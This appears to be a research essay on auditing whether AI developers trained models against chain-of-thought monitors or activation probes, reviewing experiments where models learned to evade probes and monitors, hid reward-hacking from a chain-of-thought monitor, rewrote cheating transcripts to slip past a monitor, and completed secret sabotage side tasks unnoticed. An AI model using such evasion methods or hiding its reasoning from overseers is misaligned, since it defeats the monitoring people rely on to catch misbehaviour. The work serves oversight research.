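
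Hubinger called the choice of elicitation probably the trickiest part. He thought current models would fail to avoid the monitor even if evaluators trained them directly to do so, but that such training would be too strict a test in the long run. He thought evaluators should instead apply about as much pressure as the model could have faced in its real training.

An experiment in Anthropic's April report shows that the result of a monitorability test can depend on how much help the evading model gets. Anthropic took transcripts of a model cheating for higher reward, which its training monitor reliably caught, and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to look less suspicious. When Mythos Preview had one attempt at each transcript, every type of cheating still triggered enough alarms to count as a severe issue. When it had up to 50 edits and could see the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the types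 fell below that level. The monitor read transcripts, not activations, and the cheating was not sabotage.

Anthropic regarded the condition with many edits as unrealistic because it doesn't train its models against this monitor. If that statement were false, the result with many edits might be the more relevant one. The no-training promise therefore still matters when evaluators test monitorability. To decide how hard to push the model, they need evidence about how much pressure its training applied.

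### Objections in the same discussion

The discussion was mostly about chains of thought and model architectures, but several of the objections also apply to probes. A participant who wanted companies to rule out certain architectures in advance argued that Hubinger's rule would take effect at the worst possible moment. By the time a company can run the test, it has spent a great deal on the model and badly wants to use it. Its staff would argue about whether the elicitation was fair and whether an improved monitor was good enough, always under pressure to deploy. Because repeating a training run is so expensive, the company would probably try a little fine-tuning to "fix" monitorability instead. This might change the test result more than the model's real ability to evade a monitor, and the problem with known forensic tests would return.

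Hubinger replied that it is easier to stop a new technique once there is clear evidence that it does harm. The critic agreed that evidence would help but doubted that it would arrive in time. A new architecture might make hidden reasoning improve faster from one generation to the next without making the first model that uses it noticeably harder to monitor. By the time anyone noticed, the company might depend on the architecture.

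The same critic objected that sabotage tests cover only behaviours someone thought to test. A readable chain of thought can reveal a problem that nobody was looking for, but it could stop doing so while the model's test scores stayed the same. The objection applies at least as strongly to probes, because each probe looks for a single property. A developer could train against a deception probe, pass every sabotage test and still lose its chance of noticing a kind of deception that the tests left out.

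One participant defended the proposal, arguing that rules against neuralese or training on chains of thought would be too vague to enforce consistently, and that a rule about results would be easier to apply. Another doubted its premise that monitoring currently works, because monitoring had recently failed to catch models in several serious incidents. The critic suggested combining the test with a commitment on architecture, or asking companies to publish their monitorability results instead of requiring a particular score, which would give them less reason to game the results.

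### Redwood Research's reporting proposal

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (September 2026) also calls for disclosure without a pass mark. It covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes used only internally. Its main concern is "latent reasoning", complex reasoning that never appears in the chain of thought.

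The proposal has three parts:

1. Companies would regularly report how much latent reasoning their architectures may allow, with outside verification. The suggested measure is opaque serial depth, roughly the number of computing steps a model can take in sequence without writing anything that people can read. This part is mainly about architecture. As an alternative measure, companies could compare how well models perform with and without a chain of thought, which could also reveal the effects of training.
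2. Companies would share their evidence about monitorability, ideally including stress tests, and how it varies with both architecture and training method. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run experiments of their own and publish their findings, perhaps every six months.
3. Companies would publish a policy on architectures that could reduce monitorability. It would explain how they identify such architectures, what evidence would show that one is harmless, and how they weigh performance against monitorability. This part is almost entirely about architecture.

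The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several leading developers founded, also separates the two subjects in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). It advises developers, where appropriate, to avoid training chains of thought for any purpose other than improving outputs and actions. It separately advises them to prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, until interpretability methods provide similar insight.

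Opaque serial depth is a property of a model's design, so a developer can't lower it by training the model to look monitorable. But training against a probe doesn't change the depth either, so even an accurate report of it isn't evidence of whether the developer broke its promise. The evidence in the second part could reveal the damage done by a breach. As with Hubinger's test, people could dispute how hard to push the model and which behaviours to include, but a company that didn't need a particular score would have less reason to distort the results.

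None of the three parts requires a company to say whether it trained against its probes, but the proposed method of verification could easily cover that question. Redwood Research suggests that outsiders could verify the reports on architecture without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to blow the whistle to the outside reviewer. The reviewer could also ask those employees whether the company had used any probe's output to set rewards, filter data or choose which model to release.

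## Does defeating one detector defeat the others?

How much an auditor gains by keeping her test secret or choosing it at random depends on how well a model trained to evade some detectors also evades others. If the other detectors still work, she can catch a breach with a test the developer didn't prepare for, but if nearly all of them fail too, secrecy and random choice help little.

Suppose a developer trains its model against 5 of 20 published tests and the auditor then draws 4 of the 20. Each of the other 15 tests has an independent probability t of also failing to detect the breach. The developer passes all 4 tests 0.1% of the time if t is zero, 15% of the time if t is 50%, and 73% of the time if t is 90%. Its chance of passing a secret test of the same kind is t, so β, the pass rate of the most evasive breaching model, is at least t.

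Detecting a breach by comparing an old probe with a fresh one also depends on the old probe getting worse. If both still work after a developer breaks its promise, the breach has done little harm to monitoring, but the test fails to detect it.

### Experiments in which probes survived

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained a model on the scores of some probes and checked whether other probes could still detect toxic replies. They used a version of the open model Gemma-3-1B (about a billion parameters) without safety training and had it reply to toxic online comments. Each probe read the activations at one layer, averaged over the reply.

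They compared two training methods. In preference training, the model wrote five replies to each comment, a probe picked the least and most toxic, and the model learned to prefer the former. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate toxic comments while minimizing

L = L_text + λ·p(h),

where L_text measures how badly it predicts the comments and p(h) is the toxicity that the probe reads in its activations h. This method adjusts the model by backpropagating through the probe, which stays fixed. Preference training uses the probe only to choose the examples.

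The table gives the share of toxic replies after training and the AUROC of three groups of probes. AUROC here is the probability that a probe scores a toxic reply above a harmless one. The training never used the held-out probes. Wehner and Fritz fitted the retrained probes to the finished model, as an auditor would fit a new probe.

| Training | Toxic replies | Training probes | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
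|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, text classifier only | 11% | – | 86.6% | 77.0% |
| Preference, 1 probe | 14% | 97.7% | 93.8% | 92.6% |
| Preference, 10 probes | 15% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Fine-tuning, no probe penalty | 38% | 97.4% | 95.7% | 95.8% |
| Fine-tuning, 1 probe | 35% | 94.2% | 94.7% | 97.3% |
| Fine-tuning, 10 probes | 35% | 95.8% | 94.3% | 95.7% |

Training on probes did little damage to any of them. That is good for monitoring, but a forensic test would have missed the preference training. After preference training against one probe, the old probe scored 97.7% and a fresh one 92.6%, the opposite of the gap an auditor looks for. Fine-tuning against one probe produced a gap of about 3 points in the expected direction, but fine-tuning against ten produced none. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition only once and warn that the results are noisy.

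They suggest that preference training preserves the signal because the model has to distinguish replies that the probe scores differently. But the probe scored replies from the original model before training began, which may be a simpler explanation. The model never got feedback on its own changing activations, so it had no chance to learn which ones the probe would miss.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports a result more relevant to forensic testing. Models trained against a fixed harmfulness probe learned to evade it while still giving harmful answers, but fresh linear probes worked about as well as before training. Their AUROC stayed at 88% on Mistral 7B and went from 89% to 90% on Llama 3 8B.

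But an auditor could miss the way the fixed probe failed. The activations for harmful and harmless answers moved together, in the direction that lowers the probe's score, until the harmful ones fell below the alarm threshold. An auditor who compares old and fresh probes resets both thresholds first. If the two groups moved by the same amount, the reset cancels the shift and the old probe appears to work. Wehner and Fritz suspect a similar shift in their fine-tuned models. The auditor could catch this shift by also running the old probe at the developer's original threshold, but ordinary training can shift scores too.

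### Goodfire's feature rewards

Goodfire, an interpretability company, goes further and argues that developers can use probes as rewards and keep them as monitors. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B to correct its own hallucinations (false claims presented as fact). Probes flagged doubtful claims in the model's answers. The model then proposed a correction or retraction, and another probe scored the proposal. The reward was this score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance.

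The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 percentage points of that came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself, and the rest came from inserting or applying corrections as it wrote. In a single run, Prasad and colleagues found that after training, the reward probes selected good corrections about equally well whether they read the trained model's activations or the original's.

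This is a weak test of survival, because the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed text from the model being trained. They never read the activations of the model being trained, so that model could raise its reward only by changing what it wrote. Goodfire chose this design to prevent evasion, and Prasad and colleagues say that the result might change with further optimization.

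Rewarding a model with a probe's score clearly breaks a promise not to train against probes, yet here the probe kept working. An auditor who compared old and fresh probes would probably have found no sign of the violation.

*Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's shorter account, calls the survival of the probes "only a first data point". It presents the work as the first demonstration of "intentional design", Goodfire's programme for guiding training with interpretability, so the company has a commercial interest in the result. No outside group appears to have replicated it. The Zurich and Tübingen researchers who trained against harmfulness probes provide some independent support for the general idea, but they used a different method.

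### Evidence that evasion can transfer

In *Neural Chameleons*, McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues (2025) found that models can be fine-tuned so that their evasion carries over to monitors not used in training. Stronger monitors reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. The researchers deliberately trained the models to do this, using open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

Their result means that an auditor can't assume a probe will work just because the developer has never seen it. It doesn't show that transfer happens whenever a developer trains against a probe, and an accidental leak of probe scores into a reward might not cause it. But β depends on the most evasive model a developer could build, so a deliberate demonstration weakens the case for secret tests even if transfer never happens by accident.

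The kind of detector may matter more than the number. Wehner and Fritz cite work by Gupta and Jenner, who used reinforcement learning to train models to evade monitors of their activations. The models learned to evade standard linear probes, but probes that used attention or took the maximum score across a text resisted evasion. The ten probes in the toxicity experiment were all linear and all read the same layer. Their weights pointed in quite different directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.25 (identical directions would give 1), but this doesn't show that the probes would fail independently. An auditor who wants diverse tests should vary the type of detector as well as the data she fits it to.

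### Traces without a breach

Detectors can also get worse when the developer has kept its promise. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways that training can obfuscate a model's written reasoning when graders see only its final output.

Generalization is one way that defeating one detector could defeat another. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may also learn to make its reasoning look safe, because it produces both with the same parameters.

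The other comes from the order in which a model writes. Each word depends on the words before it, so safe-looking reasoning can make a safe output more likely. When the output earns a reward, training reinforces the reasoning that preceded it. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, an attempt changes the model in proportion to

R(o) · ∇[log π(z | x) + log π(o | x, z)],

where x is the prompt, z the reasoning, o the output, R the reward and π the probability that the model assigns to what it wrote. The grader sees only o, but its reward also multiplies the term for z. The researchers tested a mitigation for each mechanism, and together these gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training.

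A developer could therefore follow OpenAI's guideline that graders should not see the model's reasoning and still end up with a model whose reasoning hides misconduct. An auditor who treated such reasoning as a sign of training against a monitor would raise a false alarm.

This study concerns chains of thought, but the toxicity experiment may show a parallel in activations. The model in the first row of the table learned from a classifier of its text, not from a probe. Held-out and retrained probes did worse on it than on any other model in the experiment. An auditor looking for a general loss of detectability would have suspected this model first, even though its developer would have kept a promise not to train against probes. With only one run, the difference could be partly noise.

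Ordinary reinforcement learning can make an old probe score lower than a fresh one. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked a probe fitted to the original model while the model trained on a coding reward, with no training against any probe. The original probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while probes refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792, leaving a final gap of about 0.08.

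Drift of that size isn't inevitable. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tracked a fixed probe through reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers and found an AUROC of 92% to 99% in one set of runs. In six other runs, where the probe started out less accurate, the AUROC was about 90% to 95%. An auditor therefore has to estimate drift for each model and can't subtract a standard allowance.

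Further training can also restore some of a monitor's ability to catch cheating after a breach has reduced it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and hide it from a chain-of-thought monitor. It cheated in 86% of cases, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. They then trained the model without a monitor, rewarding reasoning that carried more information about the output while limiting how much the output could change for a given piece of reasoning. Afterwards the model cheated in 27% of cases and the monitor caught 37% of the cheating, while its false alarm rate rose from 2.9% to 3.9%.

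The repaired model is safer than the one before it, though the monitor still misses most of its cheating. A developer could complicate a forensic test by training against a monitor and then repairing some of the damage before the audit, without using the monitor again. It is unknown whether such a repair would also close a gap between old and fresh activation probes.

Anwar and colleagues found another innocent cause of lost monitorability. Training a larger model to reason more briefly lowered a rating of how fully and legibly its reasoning explained its answers, from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. A company that shortens its model's reasoning to save on computing costs could therefore leave evidence that looks like concealment.

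### The dispute over using model internals in training

The dispute over Goodfire's work is largely about whether training with one interpretability tool breaks others. In February 2026, Nanda objected to the view that researchers should keep interpretability out of training. He argued that using a model's internals might let developers specify things that its outputs can't show, such as whether it behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. He did not claim to know that this would be good for frontier models. How much such training breaks other interpretability tools was, in his view, an empirical question worth researching.

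Critics replied that they objected to a company helping frontier developers use internals in training, not to the research itself. They said auditors need interpretability as a held-out test of alignment, which was also Amodei's reason for caution. Nanda answered that he would be surprised if this were Goodfire's plan, and that it seemed like a bad one. He had said in his original post that whether interpretability is useful as a held-out test was not yet settled, and that he did not trust any existing lie detector.

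Nanda and a critic also disagreed about how soon the question would matter. Nanda thought frontier companies would find it very troublesome to add model internals to their training systems. The critic thought an engineer could do it in a few days by running a probe on the model's activations and adding the score to the reward. Nanda conceded that this method would be easier than the others. The critic's estimate looks more plausible where activation classifiers already run throughout training.

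The critic also guessed that reinforcement learning against one probe would do more to defeat other detectors than backpropagating through the probe, which might break only that probe. Nanda was less worried about reinforcement learning, but said he would rather find out by experiment. Wehner and Fritz's preference training and Goodfire's rewards both avoided backpropagation through a probe, but they can't settle the question because neither scored the model's own activations as it changed during training.

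There is more evidence on Nanda's main worry, that repeatedly refitting a probe during training might make a model lose every representation that a probe could easily read. In the Zurich and Tübingen experiments on harmfulness, fresh linear probes usually lost 4 points of AUROC or less after such training, though in one case they lost 6 on a different dataset. Some later layers also became harder to read when the researchers fitted each new probe from scratch. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* agrees with Nanda that the benefits and risks need more research.

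*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively favours more openness to training on imperfect measures of good behaviour, but concedes that such training also partly optimizes for hidden misbehaviour. An auditor needs to know how strong this effect is, and whether it hides misbehaviour from one detector or many.

### From small models to frontier training

The experiments that trained on probes used models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and short training runs. The harmfulness runs in Zurich and Tübingen took 50 steps with 16 prompts each, 800 answers in all, and Goodfire's run took 360 steps. A frontier developer can train for far longer, and a model that finds no way around a probe in 800 attempts might find one after a million. Larger models may have more ways to represent the same information, which would make concealment easier, but they may also represent honesty more clearly,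 which would help the auditor. These experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

Most of them also studied properties that are visible in the text. A probe that reads activations while a model writes an insult can pick up the insult itself, which the model can hardly hide while writing it. A lie, by contrast, may look exactly like a sincere answer. Fresh honesty probes still worked in the 14-billion-parameter model, with an AUROC of 98% to 99%, but they were tested on the same kind of instructed lies used to fit them. On a benchmark that pressures models to lie, similar probes reached only 73% before the training and 69% to 72% after it. A fresh probe that works on the auditor's examples may therefore miss the lies that matter, whether or not the developer trained against anything.

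None of these studies measured t for a developer trying to pass an audit. To do that, researchers would have to train large models against several kinds of detector at once, for as long as a real developer could afford, and then test the models with kinds of detector left out of the training. They would also need comparable models that were not trained against detectors, to separate transfer from the damage that ordinary training does.

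## What two disclosed breaches show about clean results

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that they had accidentally let graders read models' chains of thought during training. Auditors rarely have models whose training is known to have had such a leak. They can use these models to check whether any test would have revealed it.

Both cases involved written reasoning rather than activation probes, and both companies broke their rules by accident. The reward came from graders that scored the model's work and were also given its reasoning, not from a monitor that checked for misbehavior, so the pressure on the reasoning was probably weak and unfocused.

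### OpenAI's leak and the evidence that it did little harm

OpenAI showed a draft of its disclosure to Redwood Research, which then published a review. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the affected models, graders with access to the chain of thought scored 1.5% of trajectories (complete attempts at a task). Redwood was unsure whether this was a share of all the model's reinforcement learning or of only one portion, so it cautiously assumed the whole.

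To look for harm, OpenAI compared the scores given by graders that could read the reasoning with those given by graders that couldn't, and found no easily measured difference. It also tracked its monitorability score, which stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, and again the leak appeared to make no difference to the score. It did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI concluded that the leak was unlikely to have had substantial effects on monitorability.

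Redwood mostly agreed. It had no major objection to how OpenAI measures monitorability, and it judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the leak had raised about deploying the affected models. The 80% refers to the added concern, not to the probability that the leak was harmless. For example, if news of the leak had doubled someone's estimate of the risk from 1% to 2%, removing 80% of the increase would lower it to 1.2%.

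OpenAI has also added results from its full set of monitorability evaluations to the published documentation for GPT-5.4 Thinking and the older models GPT-5.2 Thinking, GPT-5 Thinking and o3. Outsiders can use these results to track monitorability across models, but not to isolate the leak's effect, because too much else changed between the models.

### Why the grader comparison could miss a small effect

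A grader that can read the reasoning will sometimes disagree with one that can't. But two graders that can't read it will also sometimes disagree if their instructions are worded slightly differently. OpenAI used the second kind of disagreement as its baseline and found that the first kind was about as common.

Redwood thought it plausible that the differently worded graders disagreed on 3% of attempts. If access to the reasoning changed the verdict on another 1%, disagreement would rise to about 4%, which would still look similar. A larger sample wouldn't entirely solve this, because one pair of prompts might produce 2.5% disagreement and another 3.5%, so an extra percentage point could come from the wording or from the reasoning.

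A count of disagreements also treats them all the same, whatever the graders disagree about. A change of wording alters scores for reasons mostly unrelated to the chain of thought, so it puts little pressure on the model to change its chain of thought. But a grader that marks down one kind of remark there pushes the model in the same direction every time.

Redwood suggested a better measurement. OpenAI could take the average difference between the rewards given with and without access, using several prompts for each kind of grader, and divide it by the standard deviation of the reward. This would show how much of the reward depended on the reasoning. Redwood also proposed a rough rule for converting such a ratio into an amount of training:

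N_eff = N · (σ_c / σ_R).

N is the number of attempts, and σ_c and σ_R are the standard deviations of the part of the reward that comes from the reasoning and of the whole reward. If σ_c/σ_R is 1 in 10,000, then 100 million attempts change the reasoning about as much as 10,000 attempts in which the reasoning alone decided the reward. The rule follows from the simplest form of reinforcement learning with small updates. Redwood knew of no strong evidence against it but said that frontier developers probably know much more about this.

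The rule is why a small effect on the grader can matter. A frontier training run is so large that even an effect too weak to detect in a comparison of graders could add up to a lot of pressure on the model. Ruling out a 1% effect also doesn't make a 0.1% effect unlikely, since Redwood would have expected small effects to be fairly common before seeing any data.

### A rare remark that training could remove

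Redwood's review describes a scenario consistent with everything OpenAI reported. In 0.1% of the attempts that the affected graders scored, the model mentions in its chain of thought that it has its own goals and seeks power. The graders lower the reward only for those attempts. The model learns to stop mentioning its goals, and its reasoning doesn't change in any other important way.

OpenAI's two checks would probably have missed this. If OpenAI had compared graders on 10,000 transcripts, about ten would have contained the remark, and the graders' disagreement rate would have risen from, say, 3% to 3.1%. The monitorability score would have stayed the same because the model would still reason openly about the tasks in the evaluation.

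In this scenario, the grader penalizes the remark in 1.5% × 0.1% of all attempts, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. The review gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is ten times too high. That figure would be correct if the 0.1% were 1%. Redwood uses 1% in a footnote about the size of the training run and may have carried it over from there.

The mistake affects the next step of the argument. Redwood says OpenAI's training may have been so large that even 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ of it would exceed the training in almost all research on how quickly reinforcement learning damages monitorability. It suggests the whole run might have used ten trillion tokens. The correct fraction of that is 150 million tokens, not 1.5 billion. If an attempt averages 10,000 tokens, which is my assumption, the model would have lost reward for the remark about 15,000 times.

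That could still be enough. In the Zurich and Tübingen experiments, small models learned to evade a fixed harmfulness probe within 800 answers, although the penalty there applied to activations and lasted throughout training. The corrected figure therefore weakens Redwood's argument without refuting it. Knowing the run's real size would help settle the matter, but OpenAI treats it as commercially sensitive.

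OpenAI partly answered this with experiments that put pressure on chains of thought. All but one of them affected more samples than the leak had in any released model. The pressure did not change the properties that OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, and Redwood found this compelling for those properties. But training may change some properties much faster than others, and the experiments did not test whether a model would stop making a rare admission. Redwood encouraged OpenAI to run variations that did.

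It put the chance that the leak had suppressed such remarks at about 3%. Even if the leak did suppress them, a monitor would probably still catch the model trying to do something damaging, because the model would reveal the attempt in its reasoning. But researchers would miss evidence that the model had bad goals, and later models trained on its outputs might inherit those goals. An evaluation of harmful actions is a poor test of whether such evidence has been lost, even if it measures those actions perfectly.

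### How much to trust the developer

Redwood's verdict depended on how it treated what OpenAI had not shown. If it assumed the missing facts supported OpenAI's conclusion, the disclosure looked very reasonable. If it ignored every claim OpenAI made without sharing evidence, the case looked somewhat weaker. The 80% figure comes from roughly this reading. If it assumed OpenAI had chosen what to report in order to persuade readers, the disclosure was "absolutely not convincing".

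These readings differ because of a few specific omissions. OpenAI's staff told Redwood that they thought the rare-remark scenario was unlikely but that they couldn't share their reasons. They or their monitors may have read enough transcripts to know that the model never made such remarks. Readers can accept this on trust but can't check it. A sceptic would also wonder whether OpenAI had run other evaluations with worse results, though nothing in the review suggests that it did.

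Redwood's access also improved the evidence. Redwood struggled with key claims in its first draft because the disclosure left out crucial information, and OpenAI then added answers to the most important questions. A developer hiding a breach would have no reason to provide such answers.

An auditor running a forensic test can't rely on the developer's account of its own training, because that account is what she is checking. The most suspicious standard therefore suits her purpose best, although ignoring undefended claims may be sensible for an ordinary safety decision. Under the most suspicious standard, OpenAI's evidence did not persuade a reviewer who otherwise mostly agreed with the company.

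### Anthropic's repeated exposures

The exposure at Anthropic was larger. The company's April report on Claude Mythos Preview, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), estimated that reward code had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. In some cases the code passed the reasoning to preference models, which score answers by what people are likely to prefer. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

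Redwood Research describes an earlier exposure in Claude Opus 4, which seems to have happened because Anthropic hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid training on chains of thought. Another earlier error exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples in Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training, when even a small number might affect behaviour.

Redwood thought that Anthropic could have found the larger error by having someone read exactly what the reward code received in 100 random attempts. If 8% of attempts are exposed, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. If 0.01% are exposed, the chance is about 1%. Redwood also suggested an automated check that changes only the reasoning in a transcript and tests whether the reward changes. It guessed that noticing the error would have taken a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for preventing it would have taken a couple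 of person-weeks. Both checks test for the leak directly, which is the main advantage of auditing the training process.

Tests of the finished model gave a much less definite answer. Anthropic reported four results that bear on whether Mythos Preview had learned to hide its reasoning:

- In SHADE-Arena, an evaluation in which a model tries to complete a secret side task unnoticed, its success rate on transcripts with long chains of thought was about 3.8%. For earlier models, it was about 0%.
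- In Minimal-LinuxBench, a similar test that Anthropic considers closer to its own use of the model, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than Claude Opus, depending on the setting.
- When an investigating agent tried to extract a secret password over long conversations, Mythos Preview kept it less reliably than Opus 4.6 did.
- When Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, it solved them just as well, so it was not relying on a code hidden in the wording.

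Only the first result clearly suggests better concealment. Anthropic said in April that it did not know whether the leak had significantly affected the model's reasoning. Mythos Preview was also far more capable than its predecessors, which alone could explain a higher success rate. It had learned from the transcripts of earlier models, and it sometimes wrote what looked like private reasoning in its visible answers, where training could legitimately act on it. These causes are hard to separate without a rerun like the one OpenAI did for GPT-5.4 Instant.

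The paraphrase test shows how a sound test can miss the harm in question. Redwood thinks that training against chains of thought mostly makes a model less inclined to write down thoughts it doesn't need to write down. Such training probably does less to help the model solve hard problems without writing. The paraphrase test uses problems for which the model does need its written reasoning, so a model that had stopped volunteering awkward remarks could pass it easily.

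Anthropic's assessment changed over the summer. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August report, quotes new estimates of the share of episodes affected:

| Model | Share of training episodes |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

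The figure for Mythos Preview is lower than the 8% reported in April, possibly because the August figures count episodes with leaked reasoning that Anthropic then trained on. Mowshowitz treats all the August figures as lower bounds, because Anthropic admitted that it once believed it had removed almost all the sources of leakage, "only to discover additional sources". He says Anthropic now believes that the leaks substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview and that the model's SHADE-Arena result reflects this, although the company sees no evidence that the reasoning became less faithful.

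The revised numbers fit that belief. Opus 4.6 had little exposure and almost never completed a side task unnoticed when it used a long chain of thought, while Mythos Preview had about 25 times as much exposure and sometimes succeeded. But comparing only two models can't separate the effect of exposure from that of capability. Results for later models, which had less exposure than Mythos Preview, would help if those models are at least as capable.

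An auditor could also look for differences within a single model. A reader of Redwood's article wondered whether the model's control over its reasoning differs between software engineering, where the April report found no leak, and the three affected areas. This comparison would hold the model's overall capability fixed and wouldn't require another training run. A difference would suggest that the leak had an effect, as long as earlier models didn't show the same difference. Even without a difference, the leak might still have done harm, because a habit learned in one area can spread to others. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

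Even clear damage might not have come from the leaks. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models write down significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and that Anthropic's training is largely responsible. But he doesn't think the accidental leaks are the main cause. He suspects that private reasoning and visible output aren't strongly separated in these models, so ordinary training on the output also shapes the reasoning. If he is right, an auditor who found unusually sparse reasoning in one of these models and concluded that graders had read it would be correct partly by luck, because the leak wasn't the main cause of the sparseness.

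### No breach and no measurable effect

A developer can breach its promise during training without any measurable effect showing up in tests of the finished model. The rerun of GPT-5.4 Instant let OpenAI compare training with and without the leak, and the monitorability score did not distinguish them. This is good evidence that the leak did no large, general harm, but it also means that an auditor using the score as a forensic test would have cleared a model that she should have flagged. For a leak of this size, a clean score would have been about as likely with the leak as without it, though a single comparison can't establish the exact odds.

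The clean result for GPT-5.4 Thinking has at least two possible explanations. The leak may have taught the model nothing, in which case even a perfect test of its behaviour would find no damage. Or the leak may have removed something too rare for OpenAI's tests to detect. Redwood thinks the first explanation is much more likely. But graders read the reasoning in both cases, so the clean result could not have shown that OpenAI had kept them from reading it.

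Outsiders had formed a favourable view of OpenAI's practice partly from how its models behaved. In its article on Anthropic's errors, Redwood praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its chains of thought free of such pressure. It gave two reasons: OpenAI's models, such as o3, seemed quite willing to describe their intent to misbehave, and Redwood had heard that staff were working hard on the problem. OpenAI's disclosure came later. The inference from behaviour may have been correct for o3, but it was wrong for some of the company's newer models.

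Leaks of probe scores into the reward might have quite different effects from leaks of chains of thought to a grader. A grader that happens to see a chain of thought may ignore most of it, whereas a deception score in the reward acts on one property in every attempt it covers, so the same share of exposed attempts could do more damage. But a new probe may still detect what the old one misses, while no reader can recover a thought that the model has stopped writing down.

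A developer that deliberately set out to change what its monitors report would probably apply pressure to much more than 1.5% or 8% of its training, which should make the effect easier to detect. But it could also choose a form of pressure that the auditor's tests miss, and it would not want to investigate itself. OpenAI knew which graders had seen the reasoning and at which stages, and Anthropic knew which environments were affected. Both had the earlier checkpoints and could have repeated parts of the training. An outside auditor looking for a leak of the same size would usually lack that knowledge and have less access.

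## How far a clean result should move belief

An outside auditor first has to estimate how likely it is that the developer broke its promise. She might base this estimate on the company's controls and on how often other companies have broken similar promises. She then has to decide how much a clean result should change her estimate.

Bayes' rule is simplest to apply in terms of odds, which are one probability divided by another. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that the developer kept its promise and a 20% chance of a breach, the odds of compliance are 4 to 1. After a clean result,

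new odds = old odds × L, where L = (1 − false alarm rate) / miss rate.

A clean result multiplies the odds of compliance by the likelihood ratio L, which is one minus the test's false alarm rate, divided by its miss rate. With a false alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 30%, L is 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2. Odds of 4 to 1 therefore rise to about 12.7 to 1, so the probability of compliance rises from 80% to 93%.

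The miss rate matters far more here than the false alarm rate. Eliminating false alarms would raise the likelihood ratio only from 3.2 to 3.3, while halving the miss rate would double the ratio. To move from 80% to 99% confidence that the developer kept its promise, the auditor would need a ratio of about 25, which requires a miss rate below 4%.

### Who the test clears

A test's chance of missing a breach depends on who committed the breach and what they knew. It is more likely to catch an accidental leak than a breach by a developer that prepared for the test.

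Financial auditors make the same distinction. Willoughby's *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud* explains that under ISA 240, the international auditing standard on fraud, auditors may be more likely to miss a misstatement caused by fraud than one caused by error, because people who commit fraud may conceal it. The warning still applies under the revised standard, according to Crowe's *Fraud Risk in the Financial Statement Audit*.

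The table works through an example with invented starting figures. The miss rate is 30% for accidents, 70% for selection among versions (which leaves only faint traces), and 95% for a deliberate breach by a developer that prepared for the test. The false alarm rate is 5%, so a compliant model passes 95% of the time.

| What happened | Probability before the test | Chance of a clean result | Product | Probability after a clean result |
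|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 80% | 95% | 76.0% | 88.7% |
| Accident | 12% | 30% | 3.6% | 4.2% |
| Selection | 6% | 70% | 4.2% | 4.9% |
| Deliberate breach | 2% | 95% | 1.9% | 2.2% |

The products add up to 85.7%, the overall chance of a clean result. Dividing each product by that total gives the last column. The probability of any breach falls from 20% to about 11%. The probability of an accidental breach drops by almost two thirds, while that of a deliberate one rises slightly.

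A clean result makes both compliance and a deliberate breach a little more probable because it makes accidents and selection less probable. A developer that prepared for the test passes exactly as often as a compliant one, so compliance remains 40 times as likely as a deliberate breach. The rise in the probability of a deliberate breach therefore does not mean that the clean result is evidence of cheating.

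A clean result also can't settle a disagreement about whether the company is honest. Suppose a more suspicious reader starts with a 20% probability of a deliberate breach and a 62% probability of compliance, and agrees with the auditor about everything else. After the clean result, he should raise those probabilities to 22% and 69%, and he and the auditor will still disagree about the company's honesty as much as they did before.

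If the test had reported a breach instead, the most likely explanation would be an accident, at 59%. A false alarm would have a probability of 28%, selection 13%, and a deliberate breach less than 1%. So an auditor who gets an alarm from this test should first help the company look for a leak.

Redwood Research's 80% judgement about OpenAI's leak is a different kind of figure, because Redwood already knew that the breach had happened.

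### Why more tests stop helping

An auditor who wants stronger evidence than a likelihood ratio of 2 or 3 can run more tests. Suppose she runs five that each miss 30% of breaches, and their misses are independent. The chance that all five miss a breach is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. Ignoring false alarms, five clean results have a likelihood ratio of about 400, which would raise odds of 4 to 1 that the developer kept its promise to more than 1,600 to 1.

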